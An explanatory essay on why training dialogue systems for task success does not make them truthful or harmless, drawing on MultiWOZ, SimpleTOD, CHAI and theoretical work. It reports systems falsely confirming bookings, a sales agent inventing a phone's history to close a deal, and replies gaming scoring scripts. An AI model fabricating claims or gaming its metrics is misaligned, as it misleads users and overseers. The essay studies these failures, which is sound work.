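# Why training a dialogue system for task success does not make it truthful or harmless

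## End-to-end dialogue systems, truthfulness and harmlessness

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. Task-oriented systems help users do things such as book a hotel room or find a train. Open-domain systems, often called chatbots, converse on any topic. Both kinds have objectives, but task-oriented systems typically have a well-defined performance measure tied to completing the user's task, as Henderson, Sinha and colleagues note in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017).

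In an end-to-end dialogue system, one trained model generates each reply directly from the conversation so far, without hand-written templates. Developers can train such a model to score well on its task, but the score may not measure whether its statements are true or its replies are safe. A system can therefore complete bookings reliably and still tell users false or dangerous things.

### The older design: a chain of modules

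Until the late 2010s, most task-oriented systems were chains of separate components. For typed conversation, Henderson and colleagues list four: a language interpreter, a state tracker, a response generator (usually called the policy) that picks what to do next, and a natural language generator that puts the choice into words.

A hotel booking shows the chain at work. Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *MultiWOZ*, released 10,438 written conversations about travel around Cambridge, in which one crowd worker played a tourist and another played a clerk with access to a database. One sample task tells the tourist to find a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, book it for three people and five nights from Monday, and get the reference number. Suppose the user has already described the hotel and now writes that the suggested one is fine, for three people, five nights, from Monday.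 A modular system handles the turn like this:

1. The language interpreter converts the sentence into labelled values: people = 3, nights = 5, day = Monday.
2. The state tracker adds these to the values from earlier turns: area = centre, stars = 4, wifi = yes.
3. The system looks up the hotel and sends a booking request, and the policy selects an action from a fixed list. For hotels the MultiWOZ list includes offering a booking, confirming one, declining one and reporting that nothing matches.
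4. The generator takes the template for that action, perhaps "Your room at [name] is booked, reference [number]", and fills the gaps with database values.

This system can still tell the user something false, for example if the interpreter mistakes Monday for Sunday or the database is out of date. But the developer can read every template before launch, and can block the confirmation template until the booking service has returned a reference number. If no template mentions breakfast, the system's replies will contain no claims about it. However, the replies are stiff, and mistakes in early modules tend to carry through to later ones.

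### One model for the whole turn

In *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues (2020) replaced the chain with a single language model, SimpleTOD. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and it writes by choosing likely pieces one after another. SimpleTOD represents every step of the old chain as text, so one model can produce all the steps in sequence.

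For the same hotel turn, SimpleTOD reads the conversation C and writes a belief state B, a line such as "hotel area centre, hotel stars 4, hotel book people 3, hotel book stay 5, hotel book day monday". Ordinary code runs that line as a database query and appends a short summary D, which gives the number of matches and, in some versions, whether the booking went through. The model then writes a list of actions A and finally the reply S:

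B = SimpleTOD(C)
A = SimpleTOD(C, B, D)
S = SimpleTOD(C, B, D, A)

SimpleTOD is only partly end-to-end, because its reply contains placeholders for the hotel's name and reference number, which code fills in afterwards. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, reserve "end-to-end" for systems with no intermediate representation of meaning, and Hosseini-Asl and colleagues themselves call the term overloaded. Present-day assistants generally write the names and prices directly, without placeholders.

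Even in the halfway version, the model writes the words around the placeholders, and no developer has read them in advance. The version of SimpleTOD with the best combined score used no database summary. On MultiWOZ 2.1, it completed 70.5% of conversations successfully, against 67.1% for a version that received live match counts. The researchers attribute this partly to names in the annotations that sometimes conflict with names in the database. In a sample conversation from the version without the summary, a user asks for eight train tickets to Ely, and the model writes "booking was successful", followed by placeholders for the fare and the reference number. Nothing in the model's input indicated whether any booking had gone through, so the sentence is a fabrication, meaning a specific factual claim with no support in the information the system received. The reply looks correct because the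 human clerk in the transcript had written the same thing. The model produced it because clerks in the training conversations tend to write it at that point.

### The stages of training

Developers train these systems in stages. The first stage produces a pretrained model, which learns only to predict text from a large corpus. For a text made of pieces x₁ to xₙ, training lowers the quantity −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), which penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the piece that came next. Most of the system's fluency comes from this stage. SimpleTOD reached its 70.5% success rate starting from a compact version of OpenAI's GPT-2, while a network of the same size starting from random values reached 49.6%. The model also learns the errors and social biases in the corpus.

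The second stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. SimpleTOD was fine-tuned on the MultiWOZ conversations with the same objective of predicting the text, including what the clerk wrote, so it learned to imitate those conversations.

SimpleTOD stopped there, but other systems go on to reinforcement learning (RL), which makes outputs with a higher reward more likely. The reward is a number, called a task reward when it measures success at the job. In *CHAI*, for instance, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 on bargaining conversations and then used RL to steer it towards higher sale prices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is the score from a second model, called a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement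 Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), this model learns from crowd workers' choices between pairs of replies.

### How developers score task success

A selling agent's score can be as simple as the closing price, but booking systems need a definition of a completed request. *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* (2020) counts a conversation as successful only if the system has supplied all the requested information and the booked entity meets every constraint the user gave. The usual MultiWOZ scores are similar. The Inform rate is the share of conversations in which the last hotel, restaurant or train the system offered fits the user's goal. The Success rate also requires that the system mentioned every detail the user wanted, such as a phone number or postcode. Developers try to improve these scores directly. For example, *DORA* (2021), a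 method for training dialogue policies, is designed to raise the Inform rate and especially the Success rate.

In *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) re-scored thirteen systems under identical conditions and explained how the scoring script works. The script scores replies before their placeholders are filled in. If a reply contains the name placeholder, the script looks up which entities match the current state of the conversation. If it contains the phone placeholder, the script counts the phone number as provided. The remaining words do not affect either rate.

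In one of their worked examples, a user who wants cheap Chinese food asks UBAR, a system built on GPT-2, to book a restaurant and send the address. UBAR replies that it has booked the restaurant and gives the address. But the user has not given a day, a time or a number of people, and the human clerk in the original conversation asked for all three at this point. The script counts the conversation as a full success because the restaurant fits the request and the reply includes the address and postcode. The script has little way to check the booking, since the MultiWOZ database holds no information about whether a booking is available.

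Nekvinda and Dušek also print the thirteen systems' answers to a question about Cambridge University's botanic gardens. A system called MarCo describes the gardens as a nightclub, and two others describe them as a museum. One system gives the entrance fee as four pounds and two list entry as free, so at least one of those answers is wrong. Over the whole test set, MarCo scored 94.5% on the Inform metric, slightly above the 93.7% for the human clerks' replies.

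LAVA, a system trained with RL, scored highest, with 95.9% Inform and 93.5% Success, better than the human replies on both. It also used only 708 distinct three-word sequences, compared with 25,212 in the human replies. Its answer about the gardens and its answer to a user looking for an expensive restaurant are almost word for word the same, each giving a name, address, postcode and phone number. Such replies are close to ideal for a score that counts details, regardless of how users experience them.

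A third common score, BLEU, measures how closely the wording overlaps with a human reply, so a fluent but false reply can still score well. People can also read and judge whole conversations, but only two of the thirteen systems had been evaluated this way. Dinan and colleagues find a similar gap for open-domain systems, where the usual evaluations measure how human-like or engaging a system is and none directly takes safety into account.

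### Truthful, honest and harmless

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it internally represents everything it states as true. Because perfect truthfulness is out of reach, in practice a system counts as truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods. An evaluator can test truthfulness by comparing statements with the world, but testing honesty means comparing them with something inside the model, which requires a view of what it means for a model to believe something.

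Suppose the hotel's database entry lists free wifi, but the hotel began charging for it last week. A reply that the wifi is free is false, but it is honest because it matches everything the system represents about the hotel. Evans and colleagues describe how training itself could lead to the same result. If training rewards a false statement and penalises only dishonesty, the easiest solution may be a model that internally represents the falsehood as true, which they call "strategic delusion".

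Now suppose a user asks whether they need to hurry, and the system replies that only one room is left at this price. This is true, but forty identical rooms are available for a pound more. Most users would wrongly conclude that rooms were scarce, even though the reply would pass a sentence-by-sentence truth check.

Whether such a reply counts as honest depends on the definition, and papers define honesty differently. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which set out the widely used goal of "helpful, honest and harmless" assistants, includes avoiding deception in honesty, so the reply about the last room is not honest by that definition. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines honesty in the same framework as giving accurate information, including about the system itself, which is closer to what Evans and colleagues call truthfulness. A result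 about an "honest" model may therefore concern accuracy, sincerity or the absence of deceit. The narrow sense, a match between statement and internal representation, has the advantage of distinguishing mistakes from insincerity.

A harmless system gives replies that do not injure, demean or endanger users or third parties. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* requires that a system cause no offence and give no dangerous assistance. Experiments often let raters decide what counts as harmless. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowd workers could mostly interpret the word as they saw fit. A reply can be harmful even if it is true, as a workable plan for robbing a bank may be, and a false reply can do little harm, since a user who reads that a botanic garden is a nightclub will probably just be puzzled.

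### Three kinds of unsafe reply

Dinan and colleagues sort the ways in which a conversational system can cause harm into three "effects".

In the instigator effect, the system itself produces harmful content. One example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched and then shut down in March 2016 after it produced offensive posts. What counts as harmful can depend on the audience. For example, one system read out a news item announcing that Santa Claus is definitely dead, which is a problem only if a child is listening.

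The yea-sayer effect is a dialogue system's agreement with harmful content from the user. When a tester wrote that women exaggerate their problems at work, Microsoft's later chatbot Zo answered "Heck women" with a sad face. A reply such as "I agree with you" is harmful only when it follows a harmful message, so a filter that checks each reply in isolation will miss it. Cleaner training data does not fully solve the problem either. Dinan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained on filtered conversations produced less offensive text but still responded inappropriately to abuse.

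The impostor effect arises when a user receives unsafe advice in a medical or emergency setting from a system that appears competent to give it. In one recorded test, a person taking the opioid OxyContin for back pain told Apple's assistant Siri their plans for the evening and asked how many drinks they could have. Siri set a "chronic back pain" alarm for 10 p.m. The person concluded that drinking until ten was fine, which could have been fatal. Siri had offered no medical opinion, but it had failed to detect that a mistake on this question could be dangerous.

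Dinan and colleagues developed these categories for open-domain chatbots and note that the problems also occur in non-neural systems. The categories apply fairly easily to task-oriented systems too. If a user asks in insulting terms for a hotel far from some ethnic group, an end-to-end model that agrees and finds a room shows the yea-sayer effect while satisfying every condition of the Success rate.

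### "No guarantee" and "always fails"

A high task score does not guarantee truthful or harmless replies. A single high-scoring system that states falsehoods is enough to establish this, and the benchmark examples above already point that way. This does not mean that task training always produces falsehood or harm, which is a much stronger claim that the scoring rules give some reason to doubt. For example, the Inform rate penalises a system for offering a hotel in the wrong part of town, so training on it favours accuracy to at least that extent.

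Developers can also change what they reward. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than models trained to be both helpful and harmless, which remained very helpful. This is evidence against relying on helpfulness alone, and also against the idea that a system must become harmful to be useful. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't show how often a system will fail, since a system that misreports one booking in a hundred thousand has no guarantee of truthfulness, just like one that misreports half of them.

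## What a task reward leaves out

A sales agent makes the omission easy to see, because its entire objective fits on two lines. CHAI, the bargaining agent that Verma and colleagues built on GPT-2, plays the seller of second-hand goods. It learned from CraigslistBargain, a dataset of 6,682 adverts from the classifieds site Craigslist, with negotiations between crowd workers who played buyer and seller. At the end of each negotiation the reward is

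- 10 × (sale price ÷ list price) if the buyer accepts, or
- −20 if the talks end in a rejection.

To produce a reply, CHAI's fine-tuned GPT-2 reads the advert and the conversation so far and writes five candidate replies, while the program draws five candidate prices. A second network scores each of the 25 combinations. The score, Q, estimates how much reward the negotiation will earn if the seller sends that reply at that price. The program then picks one combination at random, with probability proportional to exp(Q), because always picking the highest-scoring one made the replies too uniform. One extra point of Q makes a combination about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. CHAI learns only from recorded conversations, so Q reflects how buyers in the dataset behaved.

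One of the printed conversations concerns an iPhone 5S listed at $135. The advert says the phone is in great condition with no scratches and that the seller has upgraded to an iPhone 7. When a human buyer asks about the phone, CHAI says that it comes with a charger, that the seller has used it for only a month, and that the seller bought it new from an Apple store. Nothing in the advert supports these answers. The two settle on $100, and CHAI agrees to meet the buyer at the Apple store, although it has no phone to hand over. The deal earns 10 × 100/135, or about 7.4 points, and would have earned the same if every answer had been true.

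Verma and colleagues acknowledge that, without extra terms in the objective, "there is no reason for CHAI to be truthful". They expect this to be easier to fix in RL than in ordinary language modelling, because a designer can change the reward directly. Their tests show how strongly the reward affects behaviour. Against a scripted buyer, a version rewarded only for the sale price closed 34% of its deals, while a version with a heavier penalty for rejections closed 90%. None of the five rewards they tried included a term for whether a claim matched the advert.

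However, the iPhone conversation doesn't show that the reward caused the false answers. For that, one has to compare CHAI with the same language model running without Q. Verma and colleagues print one such comparison, for a four-bedroom duplex at $3,395 a month whose advert states that the tenant pays for utilities. The plain language model tells the buyer that the rent includes utilities, and then offers the place for $2,200 to someone who has just proposed $3,000. CHAI answers correctly that utilities are extra, turns down $3,000 and settles at $3,300. So here the agent with the sales reward is the more accurate of the two, at least on utilities. (When the buyer asks about the next viewing, CHAI answers "Today", although the advert offers viewings by appointment only.)

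A competent salesman would avoid some of CHAI's other falsehoods. It tells the buyer of a nearly new wireless router that the front has a small scratch, and a few turns later that the router isn't scratched. It describes a couch and love seat as a few years old, then as brand new, and then gives their original price as $65 while asking $66. These slips look more like errors the language model had before any reward than like the result of a search for higher prices.

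A few printed conversations can't show how often either kind of error happens, and the user study didn't measure it. Sixteen people each negotiated twice with CHAI, twice with the plain language model and twice with an older agent that retrieves stock sentences. They rated fluency, coherence, relevance and human-likeness on a five-point scale. CHAI had the highest average on all four, including 3.9 for coherence against 2.7 for the plain language model. They weren't asked whether the seller's statements were true, so the iPhone conversation could have received the top rating on all four scales.

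### What a KL penalty preserves

CHAI's replies depend on both the language model and the reward, and a short derivation shows how the two combine. Developers who train a language model with RL commonly add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting version. The penalty keeps the text natural, since a model trained on reward alone can drift into unreadable language.

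Write π₀(x) for the starting model's probability of giving reply x, π(x) for the trained model's probability, r(x) for the reward, and β for the weight of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log[π(x) / π₀(x)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence between the two models, written KL(π‖π₀), which is zero when they agree on every reply and positive otherwise. Putting everything under one sum gives

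J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log[π(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))].

The quantities π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a proper distribution:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

With this definition the objective becomes J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every π. The second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π*, so π* is the only model that maximizes the objective. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives the same proof with β defined as the inverse of the penalty weight, and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the formula for π* in the same form as here. This distribution is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory to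 the language-model researchers who largely rediscovered it.

For a false reply F and a true reply T to the same question, Z cancels and the odds are

π*(F) / π*(T) = [π₀(F) / π₀(T)] × exp[(r(F) − r(T)) / β].

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. But this evidence is about what earns reward, and no term on the right depends directly on whether F is false. Falsehood can affect the odds only through the starting model's probabilities or a difference in reward. The penalty preserves the starting model's true and false replies equally.

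The same formula applies to harmful replies, with "harmful" and "harmless" in place of "false" and "true". If insults do not affect sales, training leaves them as frequent as before. Verma and colleagues warned that CHAI might produce offensive language because nothing constrained what it wrote, though they saw none before or during the study.

### The iPhone sale with invented numbers

Suppose CHAI's buyer asks about the charger, and the advert doesn't mention one. The following acceptance rates are made up for illustration. If the seller honestly answers that no charger is listed, 60% of buyers accept a price of $100. If the seller makes one up, 80% accept. At that price a sale earns 7.41 points and a rejection costs 20, so the average rewards are

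honest: 0.6 × 7.41 − 0.4 × 20 = −3.56
fabricated: 0.8 × 7.41 − 0.2 × 20 = 1.93

The gap is 5.48 points (not 5.49, because the inputs are rounded). Suppose that β is 2 and that the starting model makes up a charger 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. Training multiplies these odds by exp(5.48/2), or about 15.5, which raises them to 1.72 to 1. The system now makes up a charger 63% of the time.

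If buyers accept equally often either way, the gap is zero and the rate stays at 10%. If they accept the honest answer 80% of the time and the fabricated one 60%, the same reward nearly eliminates the fabrication:

| Penalty weight β | Fabrication sells better | No difference | Honesty sells better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 63% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 96% | 10% | 0.05% |

A weaker penalty makes the system follow the reward more closely, whatever the reward favors. In this example, 4 of the 5.48 points in the gap come from avoiding the −20 for failed deals, and the other 1.48 come from extra sales revenue. Without the −20, a β of 2 would give a fabrication rate of 19%. The designer added that term only to make the agent close deals, but it more than triples how often the agent invents a charger.

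CHAI's selection rule resembles the case where β is 1, with Q in place of r, but it chooses from only five replies. At a 10% starting rate of fabrication, all five candidates are honest 59% of the time, and then CHAI has no fabrication to select. Even with perfect scores, it would therefore fabricate the charger in about 40% of conversations, not 96%. A small pool of candidates by itself limits how far the reward can move the system.

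Real training also only approximates π*, and a given network may be unable to represent it exactly. So the formula is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size. It also makes the disagreement about task rewards fairly concrete, because it shows that whether training increases falsehood depends on whether false replies earn more reward than true ones with actual users. The acceptance rates above are invented, so they aren't evidence either way.

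### Attributes outside the objective

The penalty weight β determines how far the optimum can move from the starting model. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to represent an agent whose power is 1/β. As power grows, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outcomes, and the starting model's tendencies matter less and less.

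In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved a general result about where such unrestrained optimisation leads. They describe the world by attributes s₁ to s_L, and people want more of each. For a booking assistant, these might include completed bookings, the accuracy of its statements and the safety of its users. Each attribute sᵢ has a minimum value bᵢ. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, where the cost function C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. The machine's objective is continuous and strictly increasing in some of the attributes and omits at least one.

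**Theorem 1.** If optimising such an objective converges to a state s*, then every omitted attribute is at its floor in s*.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an omitted attribute, say accuracy, is above its floor in s*. Lowering it slightly reduces C, which is strictly increasing in accuracy, and this leaves room to raise an attribute that the objective does count, say bookings, without breaking the resource limit. The objective does not depend on accuracy and rises with bookings, so the new state scores higher than s*. This contradicts the assumption that the optimisation ended at s* with the highest possible score.

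Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result is unsurprising and that such an end state "may not even be suboptimal". A numerical example from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), shows why. The world has two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The true value of a state is x + y, but the objective counts only x. Optimising it leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), worth 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), worth 4, even though no beauty remains. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32 and is worth 6.64.

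Showing real harm requires an assumption about how much the omitted attribute matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in a second theorem that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. Neth objects that floors may not be that low, and that the theorem's main condition excludes any scale of value with a worst possible score. Neth's simpler alternative is that the end state is worse than the status quo if some omitted attribute is currently above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the status quo. This condition seems plausible for a booking assistant that now gives mostly accurate answers, because it's hard to imagine enough extra bookings to make up for answers with the lowest possible accuracy.

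### Does truth compete with the task?

The proof assumes that C is strictly increasing in every attribute. This means that giving up some accuracy always frees resources for something the objective counts. That's close to a physical fact for some attributes, since a restaurant can't spend the same hour on presentation and on serving more meals. It is less obvious for truth, because a model needs no more words or computation to say "utilities are extra" than "utilities are included".

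An honest answer may reduce the buyer's willingness to pay. If it does, the assumption holds and the theorem applies. In other cases, the true answer also sells best. The Inform rate, for instance, penalises offers in the wrong part of town. Lowering accuracy then does not make a higher score possible, so the contradiction in the proof never arises.

Many statements probably fall in between and have no effect on the score. One example may be the entrance fee of a garden that the user mentions in passing. Several end states, some accurate and some inaccurate, are then equally good by the objective, and the theorem doesn't apply to the choice between them. The KL formula does apply, and under it such errors stay as common as they were in the starting model.

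The theorem also describes the end point of an optimisation, however long that takes. As Neth points out, it gives no information about how quickly the omitted attributes fall. A developer who stops early never reaches that end point. Neither does one who keeps a substantial KL penalty, because for any β above zero the optimum leaves some probability on every reply the starting model could give.

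Adding accuracy to the objective may not be enough to solve the problem, as Cross and colleagues prove in an extension of the same model. An objective can increase with every attribute people care about and still have its maximum at a bad state if it trades the attributes off at the wrong rate. In their restaurant example, an agent's objective increases with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but its highest feasible value comes from giving up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. In the iPhone example, a penalty of less than 5.48 points for false claims would still leave fabrication with the higher score. Cross and colleagues prove only that such objectives exist, and they note that this doesn't make them likely.

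Another remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant while the machine improves the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, with a suitably chosen objective, every gain in score is then a real gain. Neth notes, however, that someone has to measure an attribute to hold it constant, and designers often leave attributes out because they are hard to measure. This is partly true of dialogue. A program can compare a claim about utilities with the advert, but there is no record of how long a seller has used a phone.

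### When truth comes free

A task reward favours truth when false replies earn less, and there are a few ordinary ways for this to happen.

The simplest way to remove the incentive to fabricate is for the user to find out in time. CHAI's reward arrives when the buyer types "accept", before anyone has seen the phone. Suppose instead that the sale counts only after a meeting in person, and that a buyer who notices the missing charger walks away, which counts as a rejection. If a quarter of the deceived buyers notice, the fabricated answer closes 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of deals, the same as the honest one, so the reward no longer favors fabrication. If more than a quarter notice, the honest answer closes more deals. Checking can therefore reverse the effect of the reward even if most buyers miss the fabrication, as long as it happens before the reward is given.

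Economists distinguish these situations by how freely a speaker can lie. In *verifiable disclosure*, a speaker can withhold information but can't lie, whereas in *cheap talk* anyone can say anything without a direct penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Navin Kartik, treats these as the two ends of a range, between which lying is possible but carries some penalty. A single product assistant can make claims across much of this range. A user can check the price at the payment page and the battery life only after some weeks of use, but can hardly ever check a claim that other customers are looking at the same item.

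Repeat purchases can also make honesty earn more reward. Suppose that a buyer who got an honest answer comes back, that a deceived one never does, and that the reward includes the later purchases. With the invented numbers above, honesty earns more if the returning buyer's purchases are worth more than about 9.1 points, which is a little over one more sale at $100. But a shop that depends on regular customers may still train its assistant on single conversations, and then the reward leaves out the later purchases that give the shop a reason to be honest.

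Developers can also compute the reward from the facts. If a booking earns points only when the hotel's system holds a matching reservation, a false "your room is booked" earns nothing. The MultiWOZ script, by contrast, scores only the text of the reply, which is how UBAR got full credit for its incomplete booking. Even a reward based on reservations covers only the claims it checks, so the assistant could confirm a real room and still falsely say that breakfast is included.

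### Listeners who expect to be misled

The invented acceptance rates assume that buyers believe the seller, but buyers who know what the seller wants might not. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens when a better-informed sender talks to a receiver who understands the sender's motives and then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy, the sender effectively divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

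Suppose a seller tells a buyer about a phone's battery health, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer wants to estimate it as accurately as possible, and the seller wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. Precise reports can't last, because the seller would always add 0.1 and the buyer would learn to subtract it. The seller can still credibly use two vague messages, "poor" for health below 0.3 and "good" for health above it. The buyer's best estimates are then the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A seller whose battery is at exactly 0.3 would like the buyer to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates. Sellers with worse batteries prefer "poor" and sellers with better ones prefer "good", so no one gains by lying. With a bias of 0.1, an equilibrium can have at most two intervals, and with a bias of 0.25 or more, the messages convey no information.

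The seller in this example still cares about the truth to some extent, since an estimate that is far too high is as unwelcome as one that is too low. CHAI's reward, however, depends only on the price and whether the buyer accepts, not on the condition of the phone. A seller with this reward sends whichever message raises the buyer's estimate most, whether the phone is good or bad, so a buyer who realises this learns nothing from the message. Economists call this outcome babbling. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything if both sides want the same thing, but every equilibrium is equivalent to babbling if their interests are exactly opposed.

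Fully sceptical buyers would therefore remove the incentive to fabricate. They would accept at the same rate whatever the seller claimed about the charger, so training would leave fabrications at 10%. Buyers would not be fooled, but the seller would be no more truthful, and buyers would have to ignore the 90% of answers that are honest. The human buyer who accepted the iPhone at $100 after hearing the made-up history had little reason to be suspicious, as a study participant who did not expect to receive a phone.

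### Misleading without false statements

Even if a developer could prevent every false statement, a task reward might still favour replies that leave users with the wrong idea. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order. By law, the prosecutor must then report the result fully and honestly, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

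With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfectly revealing investigation, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better with a test that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the result is

- 30 guilty defendants, all of whom test positive, and
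- 70 innocent defendants, of whom 30 test positive and 40 test negative.

A positive result thus means a 50% chance of guilt. At 50% the judge is indifferent, and in the model she then convicts. She convicts 60 people, 30 of them innocent, although every report was true and she reasoned without error. Her verdicts are correct in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

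The same arithmetic applies to a shop where 30% of used phones are good and customers buy only if they think a phone is at least 50% likely to be good. Its assistant can report that a phone has passed inspection, which is truthful by the definition used here even when the phone is bad. If the inspection passes every good phone and three in seven of the bad ones, the shop sells 60% of its stock, and half of the phones it sells are bad.

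The prosecutor has to report whatever the test finds, but Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the result doesn't depend on this requirement. If the prosecutor may hide results but can send only messages that the judge can verify, the possible outcomes are the same. A judge who knows what test was run treats silence as a bad sign, so hiding a result gains nothing. They also find that full disclosure is best for the sender when the sender's payoff is a convex function of the receiver's belief, meaning that it rises faster as the receiver becomes more confident. A seller whose customers pay much more for near-certainty may be in this position.

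The judge in this model is better placed than a user of a dialogue system, because the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. This knowledge limits convictions to 60%. Someone talking to a trained assistant usually can't tell how it selects the facts it mentions. A judge who mistook the prosecutor's test for an impartial one would convict on every positive result. The prosecutor could then choose a test that is always positive and get all 100 defendants convicted while reporting every result accurately.

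## Why a pretrained model states falsehoods before any task training

In the iPhone example, the starting model invented a charger 10% of the time before any reward training, and a KL penalty preserves such errors where they don't affect the reward. The 10% figure was illustrative, but real pretrained models also produce hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that involve no intent to mislead. Some hallucinations repeat falsehoods from the corpus, but others would occur even if every sentence in it were true.

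### Predicting a sentence and asserting it

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday at a named restaurant because the restaurant had good reviews. People often write sentences like this, so a good predictor gives them a reasonable probability. But when the same model generates one, it picks a likely name, dish, restaurant and day, and the result is almost certainly false. Pretraining scores the model only on how well it predicts text, whether or not the text is true.

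Pretraining teaches a model to copy falsehoods that are common in its corpus. If most pages about knuckle cracking say that it causes arthritis, a model that gives this claim a low probability will predict those pages badly, so training raises the probability. Lin, Hilton and Evans called such errors "imitative falsehoods" in TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of how far models mimic false human beliefs. Better prediction alone can't remove them, because a better predictor reproduces a popular myth more faithfully.

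Developers can address copied errors by cleaning the corpus or training against known myths. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) says that the stages after pretraining reduce some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Its main result, however, concerns a corpus with no errors.

### From writing text to checking it

Kalai and colleagues connect generating text to the yes-or-no question of whether a text is valid. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error, with |V| and |E| the number of texts in each. Let p(x) be the probability of text x in the error-free source of the corpus, and q(x) the probability that the pretrained model generates it.

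Now imagine a sorting test. Half of its items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the source, and half are errors picked uniformly from E. The model's own probabilities do the sorting: a text counts as valid if q(x) is above 1/|E| and as an error otherwise. The theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text.
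- err_IIV is the share of the sorting test that this rule gets wrong (IIV stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the source.

The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. Each error that the rule accepts as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share.

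The rule can also reject valid texts. Suppose a share m of the source falls below the threshold, which makes up m/2 of the test. Then at least m − δ of the model's own output must also fall below the threshold. Each text below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones together account for at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors, so the model's error rate is at least m − δ − |V|/|E|. This is again twice the share of the test, less the two correction terms.

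For example, suppose the corpus never mentions a person's birthday and the only valid reply is the right date, which leaves 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The rule rejects every date, including the right one, and so gets half of the test wrong. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual probability of naming a wrong date is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

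The theorem gives only a weak bound when δ is large, but pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model puts too little total probability on the texts above the threshold, multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1 and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1 lowers the training loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to that multiplier. When training reaches a minimum, the slope is zero, and so is δ, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. Consistent with the theory, the probabilities OpenAI's GPT-4 assigned on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after RL.

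### Birthdays that appear only once

Predicting the error rate for a whole class of facts requires knowing how often a question concerns a fact missing from the corpus. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once can be used to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 of the first 100 birds a birdwatcher sees belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is of a new species is about 20%.

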